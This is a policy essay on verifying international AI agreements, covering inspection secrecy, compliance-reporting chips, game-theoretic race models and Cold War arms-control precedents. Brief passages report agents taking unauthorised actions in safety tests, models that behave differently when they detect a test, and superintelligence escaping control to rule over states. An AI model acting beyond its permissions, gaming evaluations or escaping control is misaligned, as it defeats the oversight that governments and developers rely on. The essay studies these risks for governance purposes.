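Inspectors can still learn secrets when both states fear the same catastrophe. Stolen weights are as useful to a rival that fears AI as to one that doesn't, and the theft might even increase the danger, because the thief may be worse at controlling the model. Shared fear reduces the drawbacks of disclosure mainly for knowledge that governments would want others to have, such as better ways to control AI.

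Shared fear of uncontrollable AI could, however, make states much more willing to accept the risks of inspections. Coe and Vaynman did not model AI, but their reasoning can be extended to it. If the collapse of an agreement might lead to catastrophe, a cheater has more to lose from getting caught, so a lower chance of detection may be enough to deter it. The inspecting state also has less to gain from exploiting what it learns if that would restart a race it fears. If these effects lowered *L* from 70 to 60 per cent and raised *H* from 50 to 65, a deal would become possible even though the inspectors still saw the same secrets.

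The second of these effects depends on what the inspecting state believes. If only the inspected state fears catastrophe, the inspecting state can still benefit from what its inspectors learn. A government that fears catastrophe would therefore take a serious risk by opening its laboratories to one that doesn't.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that fear makes states readier to accept inspections. Baker and colleagues cite the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis and of the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can lead even rivals to cooperate quickly. They add that states might still insist on verification.

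### Hardware that reports only compliance

Engineers could try to reduce how many secrets inspectors see. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a small additional processor with each AI chip, inside a secure enclosure. The processor could report whether the chip had followed agreed rules, without revealing the chip's work. Some versions could also block forbidden work.

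Each side would worry that the other had built a secret way into the device. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they think similar flaws might be even harder to find in physical defences. Rivals could design the device together and make each other justify every choice. Or each could supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed.

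Random testing would be better at catching widespread tampering than a single compromised device. If inspectors closely examined one device in every 1,000, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Such testing could help enforce a limit on large training runs, which need many chips. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model, and the inspectors would have a one in 1,000 chance of picking it. Aarne and Petrie therefore want inspectors to watch the factories and track the chips as well.

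Even a device that worked perfectly would leak something. Daley points out that a long series of compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An adversary could combine these reports with satellite images and hiring records, or keep them until it had better tools for analysis. He wants systems to have *filterability*, meaning they separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that leaks can be controlled this way across a whole agreement with a hostile state.

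A neutral inspectorate could also promise to report only violations. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides would have to trust the inspectorate, and note that the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

### Equal limits and unequal burdens

The leading country may have more to lose than its follower even if both accept the same rules, because it probably has more secrets worth stealing. A fixed cap would also let the follower keep advancing until it reached the cap, so the leader would lose its lead even if nobody cheated. A freeze at current levels would protect that lead but keep the follower in second place. Daley thinks a leader that expects a lasting and decisive advantage would have no incentive to accept monitoring, though a follower might welcome it.

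One reply is that the leader would lose less by pausing than it seems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there would be less and less left to copy. If both stopped, neither would lose ground to the other.

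Gan's numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the follower's resources. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the risk of exposing secrets. If inspections helped the follower copy the leader's methods, the leader would give up more than Gan estimates.

Governments could also compensate the state that bears the larger burden. In Scher and Thiergart's imagined agreement to avert a war, China might receive access to the previous generation of American models. It is harder to see what a follower could offer the leader. Much of the leader's reward would be a lower risk of catastrophe, which is worth little to a government that doesn't believe in the risk.

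### Suspicion about motives

A state that calls for a slowdown in the name of safety might really want time to catch up. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three reasons governments negotiate limits on weapons: to disarm, to make war less likely by keeping the military balance stable, and to gain an advantage. Governments have often pursued several of these at once, as the Nixon administration did in negotiating the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A suspicious government may therefore be right that its rival is seeking an advantage, even if the rival also sincerely fears uncontrollable AI.

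Fear of falling behind had already affected domestic laws by 2025, according to Baker and colleagues. American lobbyists argued that strict safety rules would let China overtake the United States. The Chinese government retreated from its own stricter proposals amid discussion that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

Good verification could make each state's sincerity matter less. If a limit binds both sides, and each can tell in time whether the other is complying, neither has to guess why the other signed. But verification doesn't help governments decide what to limit. A state could sincerely propose a safety threshold that fell just above its own best system and just below its rival's.

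### Dong Ting on proof and trust

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes this suspicion from the Chinese side. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) begins with 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute found during controlled tests of agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Dong accepts that advanced AI poses real dangers, but argues that American terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" also serve as industrial policy, because they protect chosen companies and make export controls look respectable.

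Dong's main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected institutions. Dong claims that access depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record, but gives no data, and a company worried about cyberattacks might have chosen similar institutions. Still, if a company or government can cite a real danger to justify shutting out a competitor, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether its purpose is safety or rivalry.

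Dong thinks China and the United States should cooperate first and rebuild trust afterwards, the reverse of what people often suggest. The Cold War superpowers used earthquake sensors, satellites and inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. Dong wants AI developers to accept tests that third parties can repeat, and to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

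Dong sees limited guidance in arms control beyond that. AI inspectors should assume, as arms inspectors did, that states may try to evade them. But a missile stays the same after an inspector has counted it, whereas developers update their models rapidly. The models are also opaque and may behave differently when they detect a test. Dong concludes that a single certificate is not enough, and that verification must be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

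Dong is probably too optimistic about the technology in claiming that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. A well-designed proof may do this under ideal conditions, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough to resist a determined state.

Each government would have more reason to trust jointly designed tests, because its own scientists would have helped to write them, but those scientists could also tell the country's developers how to pass. Baker and colleagues note that developers can cheat more easily if they know what is in a test.

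## Whether fear of catastrophe removes the incentive to cheat

Inspectors would have much less to do if neither government wanted to cheat. Some researchers think fear of uncontrollable AI could remove the desire to cheat, because a government that secretly built such a system would endanger itself along with everyone else.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that an uncontrollable system harms its builder too. People who want their country to race for AGI tend to picture it as a weapon that serves its owner. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) identifies an unstated assumption in this view, that the state which develops AGI can control it and will gain power by having it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence might enable the state that controlled it to rule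 over all the others, but might itself rule over them if it escaped control.

If an uncontrollable AI system would endanger even the country that built it, a government gains nothing by building one in secret. Secrecy can protect the government from sanctions or sabotage, but not from the system itself.

If two rival governments both believe that uncontrollable AI would be catastrophic for them no matter who builds it, each prefers to comply with an agreement as long as the other does, and would cheat only from fear that the other will. Their situation is then a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt or an assurance game.

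The weak point in the argument that fear removes the incentive to cheat is that governments would be deciding whether to build a system that might be uncontrollable. Hardly any government would build one that it knew to be uncontrollable, but a government that put the chance of losing control at 10 per cent would expect to succeed nine times in ten, and might well be tempted. Whether fear removes the temptation depends on how large the danger looks compared with the prize.

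### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give payoffs for both games. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first and country B's second. The ranking of the payoffs matters more than their size.

People who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

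If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real situation is closer to a trust dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
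| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too, because it gets 5 instead of 3. But if B races, A still prefers to race, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither country would gain by changing course alone.

The first step from one payoff table to the other lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing increases the risk of several kinds of catastrophe. This makes a mutual race worse but doesn't change either side's choice. A still does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B races.

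They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because AGI may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. One of their reasons is that a system outside anyone's control gives no state an advantage. Lastly, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, such as joint work on safety.

A government can dread an AI race and still want to win one. Fear removes the temptation to cheat only if racing while the other side holds back looks worse than restraint by both. Fear of losing control can have this effect because the danger comes partly from the AI system itself, so even a country with no competitors can lose control of what it builds.

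### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the main statement of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. For the sake of argument, they assume, as many advocates of an American race to build superintelligence do, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They then argue that these beliefs are reasons not to race.

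The advocates assume that an AI system could overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers. Such a system could also overwhelm its builder if it escaped control, so their assumption implies that loss of control would be as severe as it could be.

A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very quickly, because a slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Rapid improvement makes loss of control more likely, since engineers would have little time to develop new methods of control and the old ones might not work on a much stronger system. A race would also draw money and staff away from research on control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

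Katzke and Futerman describe two dangers besides loss of control. A rival that saw the decisive system coming might attack the data centres before the system was ready. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it might become powerful enough to overthrow their own country's democracy. Both dangers would remain even if engineers could control AI perfectly. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma therefore rests only partly on fear of losing control, and a government that feared only war with its rival could accept much of their case.

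They give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their description fits only if the racer gets it.) Mutual restraint is so much better than the alternatives that neither state would willingly give it up. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

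Verification lets each side see that the other is holding back, without changing the incentives. A state could instead try to make itself trustworthy by staking its reputation on a promise, so that it would lose more by cheating. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise would be enough when survival is at stake.

In their most revealing example, fear fails to prevent a race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at risk. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control itself, since China would either lose control or dominate. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk.

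The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of a similar choice during the Second World War. When scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman don't expect governments to think like this, and their argument doesn't depend on it. If the American government believed that the chance of China building the AI was only 5 per cent, it would hold back out of self-interest.

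The United States in this example fears extinction from the start. What changes its decision is a different estimate of what China will do.

Katzke and Futerman also claim that any non-negligible chance of these disasters would be enough for both states to prefer restraint. This follows more easily from their assumption that states want security rather than dominance. A government that also wanted dominance would have to weigh it against the danger.

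### How likely the catastrophe must be

Aarne and Petrie, who proposed the compliance-reporting hardware, include a model that does put a value on winning. Two powers have agreed to limit AI, and each considers cheating in secret. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and they race. Let

- the value of the agreement, if both keep it, be 1;
- the value of winning the race safely be *U*;
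- the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, be 0;
- *p* be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe;
- *q* be the probability that the first to cheat wins, if there is no catastrophe.

A cheater can expect *U* × (1 − *p*) × *q*. Compliance pays if this is less than 1.

Suppose a state values winning at 2 and the agreement at 1, and the first to cheat has an 80 per cent chance of winning. With no risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the state does better by cheating. A 25 per cent risk lowers the value of cheating to 1.2, which is still more than the agreement is worth. At 37.5 per cent the two are worth the same, and at any higher risk the state does better by complying.

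If cheating gives no head start, *q* is 50 per cent and cheating is worth 1 − *p*, so any risk of catastrophe makes compliance the better choice. Fast detection keeps the cheater's head start small, and therefore makes even a mild fear of catastrophe enough to deter cheating.

Aarne and Petrie also write, as a shortcut, that compliance is stable once *p* exceeds 1/*U*, however likely the cheater is to win. Their inequality actually gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*. The two agree when *U* is 2, as in the example above, but if winning is worth 4, the shortcut gives 25 per cent and the correct threshold is 75 per cent. Anyone who used the shortcut would be far too confident that the states that most want to win would comply.

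In their example, winning is worth at most 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. Complying is then the better choice as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. They base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was a 5 per cent or higher chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous, and because their definition of catastrophe includes war between the racing powers and misuse as well as loss of control. The figure for winning is a compromise between its value to governments that want little beyond what they already have and its value to governments that would want every extra resource they could seize.

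The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather live under foreign conquerors than be killed by AI, and they expect this to make cheating somewhat more tempting. If losing is worth 0.5 in the example above, the threshold rises from 37.5 to about 41 per cent, or from zero to 20 per cent with no head start.

But ranking catastrophe below defeat can also strengthen compliance. If the value of losing stays at 0 and the value of catastrophe falls to −5, the threshold drops from 37.5 to about 9 per cent. The effect depends on the reason for the ranking: a government has less to fear from starting a race if it has come to see defeat as bearable, but more to fear if it has come to see catastrophe as far worse than defeat.

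Aarne and Petrie also point out that a cheater with a very large lead could slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead. Its risk of catastrophe would fall as its lead grew. A state might therefore cheat because it feared losing control of AI, if it was confident that its lead would give its engineers time to prevent that.

### Why a leader and a laggard choose differently

States rarely start from equal positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The contest can end in three ways for each state. It can win safely, which is worth 1. Its rival can win safely, which is worth less than 1, or 0 if the winner takes everything. Finally, the winner can lose control, causing a catastrophe for both states whose harm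 can be many times larger than the value of winning.

A state that races improves its chance of winning but accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses to put safety first runs no such risk. Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a catastrophe must seem to each state before it prefers to pause.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest that the better-placed state usually wins. A cost of 2 means catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

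| | Pauses if the rival pauses, once the cost reaches | Pauses even if the rival races, once the cost reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Frontrunner with an 88 per cent chance | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12 per cent chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states both race if the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. Between those values they face a trust dilemma, in which mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.

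The unequal states have very different incentives. Racing against a paused rival would raise the frontrunner's chance of winning only from 88 to 97 per cent, which is hardly worth a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. It would raise the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 per cent. If both rate the harm of catastrophe at 2, they fear it equally, but the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because it has more to gain. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

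Whether states would pause also depends on how much they would lose by being defeated. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the harm from a catastrophe at which two equal states would pause together would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. A promise by the leader to share the benefits of AI could therefore make states willing to pause with less fear of catastrophe.

When both states pause in this model, one of them still eventually develops superintelligence safely, and the frontrunner remains the likely winner, so it gives up very little by pausing. Under an indefinite ban, nobody would win, and the frontrunner would lose the most. This helps to explain why Roussel and colleagues find leaders so willing to stop, while Daley expects a leader confident of a lasting advantage to refuse monitoring. The model supports a pause that preserves the leader's position better than it supports a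 lasting prohibition.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be are rising, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence suggests that concern has spread, but it doesn't show whether any government considers catastrophe 1.6 or 16 times as bad as victory is good.

### If domination seems closer than catastrophe

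Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in a short passage on geopolitics in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They think a state sees defeat by a stronger rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one. In their model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows progress, so a state that does more of it falls behind. Both states therefore do as little of it as they can get away with.

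For example, if the multiplier is 1 and both states' capabilities are 10, each state's security is 0. If one slows down for safety and reaches only 8, its security falls to −2 and its rival's rises to 2. If both slow down and reach 8, each state's security is 0, the same as when they raced.

Catalini and colleagues assume that competing governments value relative capability over absolute safety, so governments in their model cut safety. Mutual caution achieves nothing in the model because its formula for security leaves out catastrophe. The model fairly describes a government that doesn't fear losing control of AI, or one whose rivalry outweighs that fear, but it doesn't show what a government would do if the fear were strong.

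Their point about timing is harder to dismiss. In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 2 and the cheater has an 80 per cent chance of victory. At a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.8, clearly less than compliance. But a president who expects any catastrophe to come after leaving office might give it half its proper weight and act as if the risk were 25 per cent. Cheating would then seem to be worth 1.2, and the president might cheat despite judging the danger correctly.

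A rival cannot use a superintelligence to dominate others until it has built one, and by then it may also be at risk of losing control of the system. For the most powerful systems, both dangers would arrive at about the same time. The difference in timing between the two dangers matters more in the years before that, when a small lead in ordinary military AI could already be frightening and nobody has seen a system that could permanently escape human control.

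### Gambling on a safe victory

A government may also cheat even though it expects disaster, if it values winning enough. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that valued territory and other resources in proportion to their amount might value winning 2 to 10 times as much as complying. At 10 times, if a cheater has an 80 per cent chance of winning, complying is the better choice only when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 87.5 per cent.

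A desperate government might risk catastrophe for a smaller prize. If it expects the agreement to leave it in permanent decline, it may value the agreement at 0.5 instead of 1. With winning worth 2, the risk of catastrophe needed to deter it from cheating then rises from 37.5 to about 69 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that is behind could offer concessions to make an agreement more attractive to the leader. The leader could also offer concessions to keep a state that is behind from cheating.

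Fear of catastrophe can outweigh the gains from cheating only if governments don't want those gains too much or don't expect to lose too much by giving them up. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are security-minded and so meet this condition, but real states may not.

### How fear becomes a reason to race

A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may see fear of losing control of AI as a reason to race. Suppose it puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent if its own developers build superintelligence first and 40 per cent if the rival's do. If the rival is otherwise certain to build it, building it first seems to cut the risk by three quarters, so greater fear of catastrophe gives this government a stronger incentive to race.

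Advocates can add that research on control needs the strongest models, both to study and to use as research assistants. Slowing down would then delay this research as well as the danger it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument in detail before replying to it.

They reply that racing makes it harder to take the care that was supposed to justify racing. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is in use for half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half as much time to use it for safety work. Many safety tests are also meant to show when developers should stop, and these lose much of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping, however bad the results. The 10 per cent in the example is therefore probably too low for a country that is racing.

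Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways catastrophe could happen, and technical work to make AI follow its developers' intentions prevents only one of them. A perfectly obedient system could still provoke a preventive war or help a small group seize power. Treaties and new laws could reduce these risks, but governments can't speed up negotiations the way they can speed up computing.

They also doubt how much a state would gain from a lead in AI. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a large one may be hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model's weights or sabotage the project. This weakens the case for risking catastrophe to gain dominance, as well as the case for racing in the name of safety.

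Their most important reply challenges the assumption that the rival is certain to build. The government in the earlier example sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control in its own project and a 40 per cent risk in its rival's. If it holds back, and the chance that the rival builds anyway is only 20 per cent, the risk of losing control is 8 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent it would accept by building first. If the government races, it may convince the rival that it has to race too, and so create the threat it meant to prevent.

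In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no real race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were still publishing the weights of many leading models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American restraint could still influence what China does, but the reply is much weaker if they are wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

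### What each government must believe about the other

The easiest part of the argument to accept is that an uncontrollable system would harm its builder. The claim that a cheater gains nothing is too strong, but the argument only requires that cheating look worse than mutual restraint. Judging by the models, a moderate risk of catastrophe could be enough for this when the prize and the cheater's head start are both small. The argument depends mostly on the remaining assumption, that both governments believe in the danger and each knows that the other does.

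Fear of catastrophe doesn't prevent a race if only one government feels it. Suppose government A sees the payoffs of the trust dilemma while government B still sees those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. A would much prefer mutual restraint, but it knows B will race, so both race, as they would if neither were afraid.

Two governments may race even if both rightly fear catastrophe and would prefer that neither raced. With the trust-dilemma payoffs given above, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is more than one in three. Suppose B is just as frightened as A, but A thinks the chance of this is only one in four and assumes that an unafraid B would race. A therefore races. B would have held back, but it knows that A doubts its fear, so it expects A to race and races too.

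Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could establish trust by showing each other that they are reliably rational. But that would not be enough. The governments that Catalini and colleagues describe are perfectly rational but still cut safety because they want different things. A state also needs to know how its rival weighs catastrophe against victory.

The formal models mostly leave out how two governments would come to share a fear of catastrophe and recognise it in each other. Aarne and Petrie give both players the same estimate of the risk. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as a fact that applies equally to both states, and list differing beliefs about it as a subject for future work. Their results therefore describe what happens after both governments share the fear and each knows that the other does.

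Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the same difficulty in a proposal to prevent a race, in which each power threatens to sabotage any dangerous AI project the other starts. The threat deters only governments that believe their rivals are alarmed enough to carry it out. A leader who doesn't realize how alarmed they are might go ahead with such a project and start a war.

Verification could partly make up for not knowing a rival's motives. A government that could see everything its rival did would not need to know why the rival was holding back. But inspections always miss something, so the government also has to judge what its rival would do unseen, which depends on whether the rival fears catastrophe.

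## How much undetected cheating a fearful state can accept

American officials argued for much of the Cold War about how many violations they could safely miss. A government that fears uncontrollable AI has to answer the same question with more at stake.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman presented the Mershon Center paper *SALT II* (1979) at a mock Senate hearing in Ohio on a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. They considered verification adequate when the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation. They saw no need to catch every breach, because the purpose was to secure the treaty's benefits and legal points had no value in themselves.

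They thought the standard was easy to meet. A new missile had to go through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, the Soviet Union would have about a 6 per cent chance of hiding all four (0.5⁴). A major programme also took at least about ten years, which left plenty of time to respond.

By the late 1980s, officials were speaking of "effective" verification. Former ambassador Paul Nitze told the Senate this meant that the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring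 and Verification in Arms Control* describes much the same standard as Nitze's. It adds that deciding whether a state has complied is a political judgement, since the evidence will almost certainly leave some doubt.

The INF Treaty shows how tolerant this standard could be. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers under the treaty. It also committed half a dozen recorded violations, such as leaving two missiles at a base and refusing for ten days to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister considers these mostly sloppiness. A more serious case emerged in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its missiles of a banned type, which the United States hadn't known it had. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to three allies. The American government concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith, but it kept the treaty and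 refused to let the matter delay START, a larger treaty on long-range weapons.

American officials could accept such surprises because a few dozen hidden missiles would not change the outcome of a nuclear war. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that the military's Joint Staff had repeatedly rated the risk from gaps in START monitoring as low.

Others disagreed about what counted as significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and counted a new long-range missile, the SS-25, among the worst. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, suggests that better technology could not end such disputes because adequacy is a political and subjective idea that groups with different interests will interpret differently.

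Some governments also used strict standards to avoid agreements. President Nixon told his chief negotiator to demand on-site inspections if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. The negotiator later wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviets would probably refuse. A government that demands near-perfect verification of AI may therefore be very frightened, or it may not want a deal.

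### When a single violation could be fatal

In the Cold War, officials judged whether a violation was significant by comparing it with the weapons both sides already had. That comparison doesn't work for uncontrollable AI, because a single system might cause a catastrophe. One training run far above an agreed limit could be fatal, even if a hundred runs slightly over it were harmless. Nobody knows what level is dangerous, so a fearful government would also have to worry about small breaches, especially if they were growing. James Baker's concern with patterns of marginal violations therefore matters more for AI than it did for missiles.

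"In time to respond" also has a stricter meaning for uncontrollable AI. Even after the Soviet Union had deployed hidden missiles, the United States could respond by deploying more of its own. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) accepts that no agreement is 100 per cent verifiable and suggests asking whether timely remedies could reverse the damage. Nothing could reverse human extinction, so inspectors would have to discover a violation before the dangerous system was running.

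Other states might not have long to catch a cheater. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a frontier data centre that took about four months to build, far less than the ten years Milburn and Watman could count on. A cheater that already had the chips and buildings would need even less time.

A state that fears a rival can have an equally strict standard for undetected cheating, because one missed breakout might end its independence. But unlike a rival's breakout, loss of control over AI would also harm the cheater, which may make cheating less likely.

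### Two opposing effects of shared fear

A government can estimate its expected loss from undetected cheating by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = probability of cheating × probability of missing it × harm

The state can then decide how large a loss it will accept and work out how good the inspections must be. Suppose it will accept a loss of 0.6 units, where an ordinary serious violation does 10 units of harm and a catastrophe does 100. The numbers here and below are illustrative.

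| Situation | Chance of cheating | Harm | Detection required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 30% | 10 | 80% |
| Catastrophic harm, equally tempting | 30% | 100 | 98% |
| Catastrophic harm, shared fear | 1% | 100 | 40% |
| Five states, all sharing the fear | 1% each | 100 | About 88% |

In ordinary rivalry, a 0.3 chance of a violation that does 10 units of harm gives an expected loss of 3 without inspections. To bring it down to 0.6, inspectors can miss one violation in five. If the harm is ten times as large and nothing else changes, they can miss only one in fifty.

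In the third row, shared fear has cut the chance of cheating to 1 per cent, so the expected loss without inspections is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The state can now accept inspections that miss 60 per cent of violations.

Shared fear lowers the detection rate a government needs only if it reduces cheating by a larger factor than it increases the harm. In this example, the harm rises tenfold and cheating falls thirtyfold. If cheating fell only tenfold, to 3 per cent, the government would need 80 per cent detection, as before, and if it fell only to 10 per cent, the government would need 94 per cent. Such a low rate of cheating is far from guaranteed, since states sometimes take grave risks in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

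The last row shows why a treaty against loss of control can need good inspections even if everyone is afraid. Small risks add up across the states the treaty has to cover, so five states that each have a 1 per cent chance of cheating create five times the expected loss from one.

The formula treats the chance of cheating as fixed, but weaker inspections would tempt more states to cheat. Suppose the government in the third row accepts 40 per cent detection, and this raises the chance of cheating from 1 to 2 per cent. Its expected loss is then 1.2, twice what it was willing to accept, and it would need 70 per cent detection to get back to 0.6.

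The formula also assumes that a violation does no harm once inspectors find it. If governments could stop only half of the violations that inspectors found, the third row would require 80 per cent detection instead of 40. The second row's requirement would be impossible to meet, because even perfect inspections would leave an expected loss of 15.

Finally, the formula leaves out what the government expects to lose without an agreement. If it expects a loss of 20 from an unrestricted race, even an agreement with an expected loss of 10 is a large improvement. The Soviet Union took a similar view of nuclear disarmament, according to SIPRI. It wanted both sides to commit to disarm first and work out inspections afterwards, while the United States wanted inspections settled first. Soviet ambassador Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear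 was still in the woods. A government that fears an AI race has some reason to agree with him, because the danger grows while negotiators argue. But if it stops its own work because of a promise nobody can check, it may only help a less frightened rival.

### What it costs to deter a secret advance

Gan derives each government's choice from what it wants instead of treating the chance of cheating as fixed. In his model, a leader and a follower agree to pause frontier AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. Each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. They share control equally if both pause or both advance, but a government that advances secretly takes all of it if the other does not respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and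 pausing reduces it by 0.2.

A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each government. An unanswered secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the cheater. By similar arithmetic, an open race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. Gan assumes this order of preferences, under which governments that see a real danger of catastrophe would still cheat if nobody were watching. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma rather than a trust dilemma.

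If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country resumes development, and both end up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating that isn't caught in time is worth 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as complying, so at any higher chance cheating is worth less than complying.

This standard is surprisingly low, because a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success. The other government can accept that risk if it trusts the deterrent to prevent any attempt. But a deterrent doesn't prevent unintended violations, such as a laboratory exceeding a limit because its staff misjudged what a model could do. A government that feared such mistakes would want a much higher chance of detection.

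The burden of monitoring grows quickly as the chance of detection rises. With Gan's figures, inspections good enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause lower each country's payoff by about 0.86, and a mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Cutting a cheater's chance of success from 68 to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring and lower each country's payoff by about 5.2. The most monitoring that either country would willingly accept gives about a 49 per cent chance of timely detection.

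### Why the agreement has a deadline

Gan's agreement becomes harder to enforce over time even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In his scenario, compute doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that broke the agreement later would have more chips and could close the gap faster. Its catch-up time would fall from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

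The response window therefore shrinks, and inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheater in time. After 18.9 months, the window falls below 6.9 months. The necessary monitoring then costs more than the pause is worth, and governments would refuse to pay for it.

| Conditions | Last month in which both governments would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
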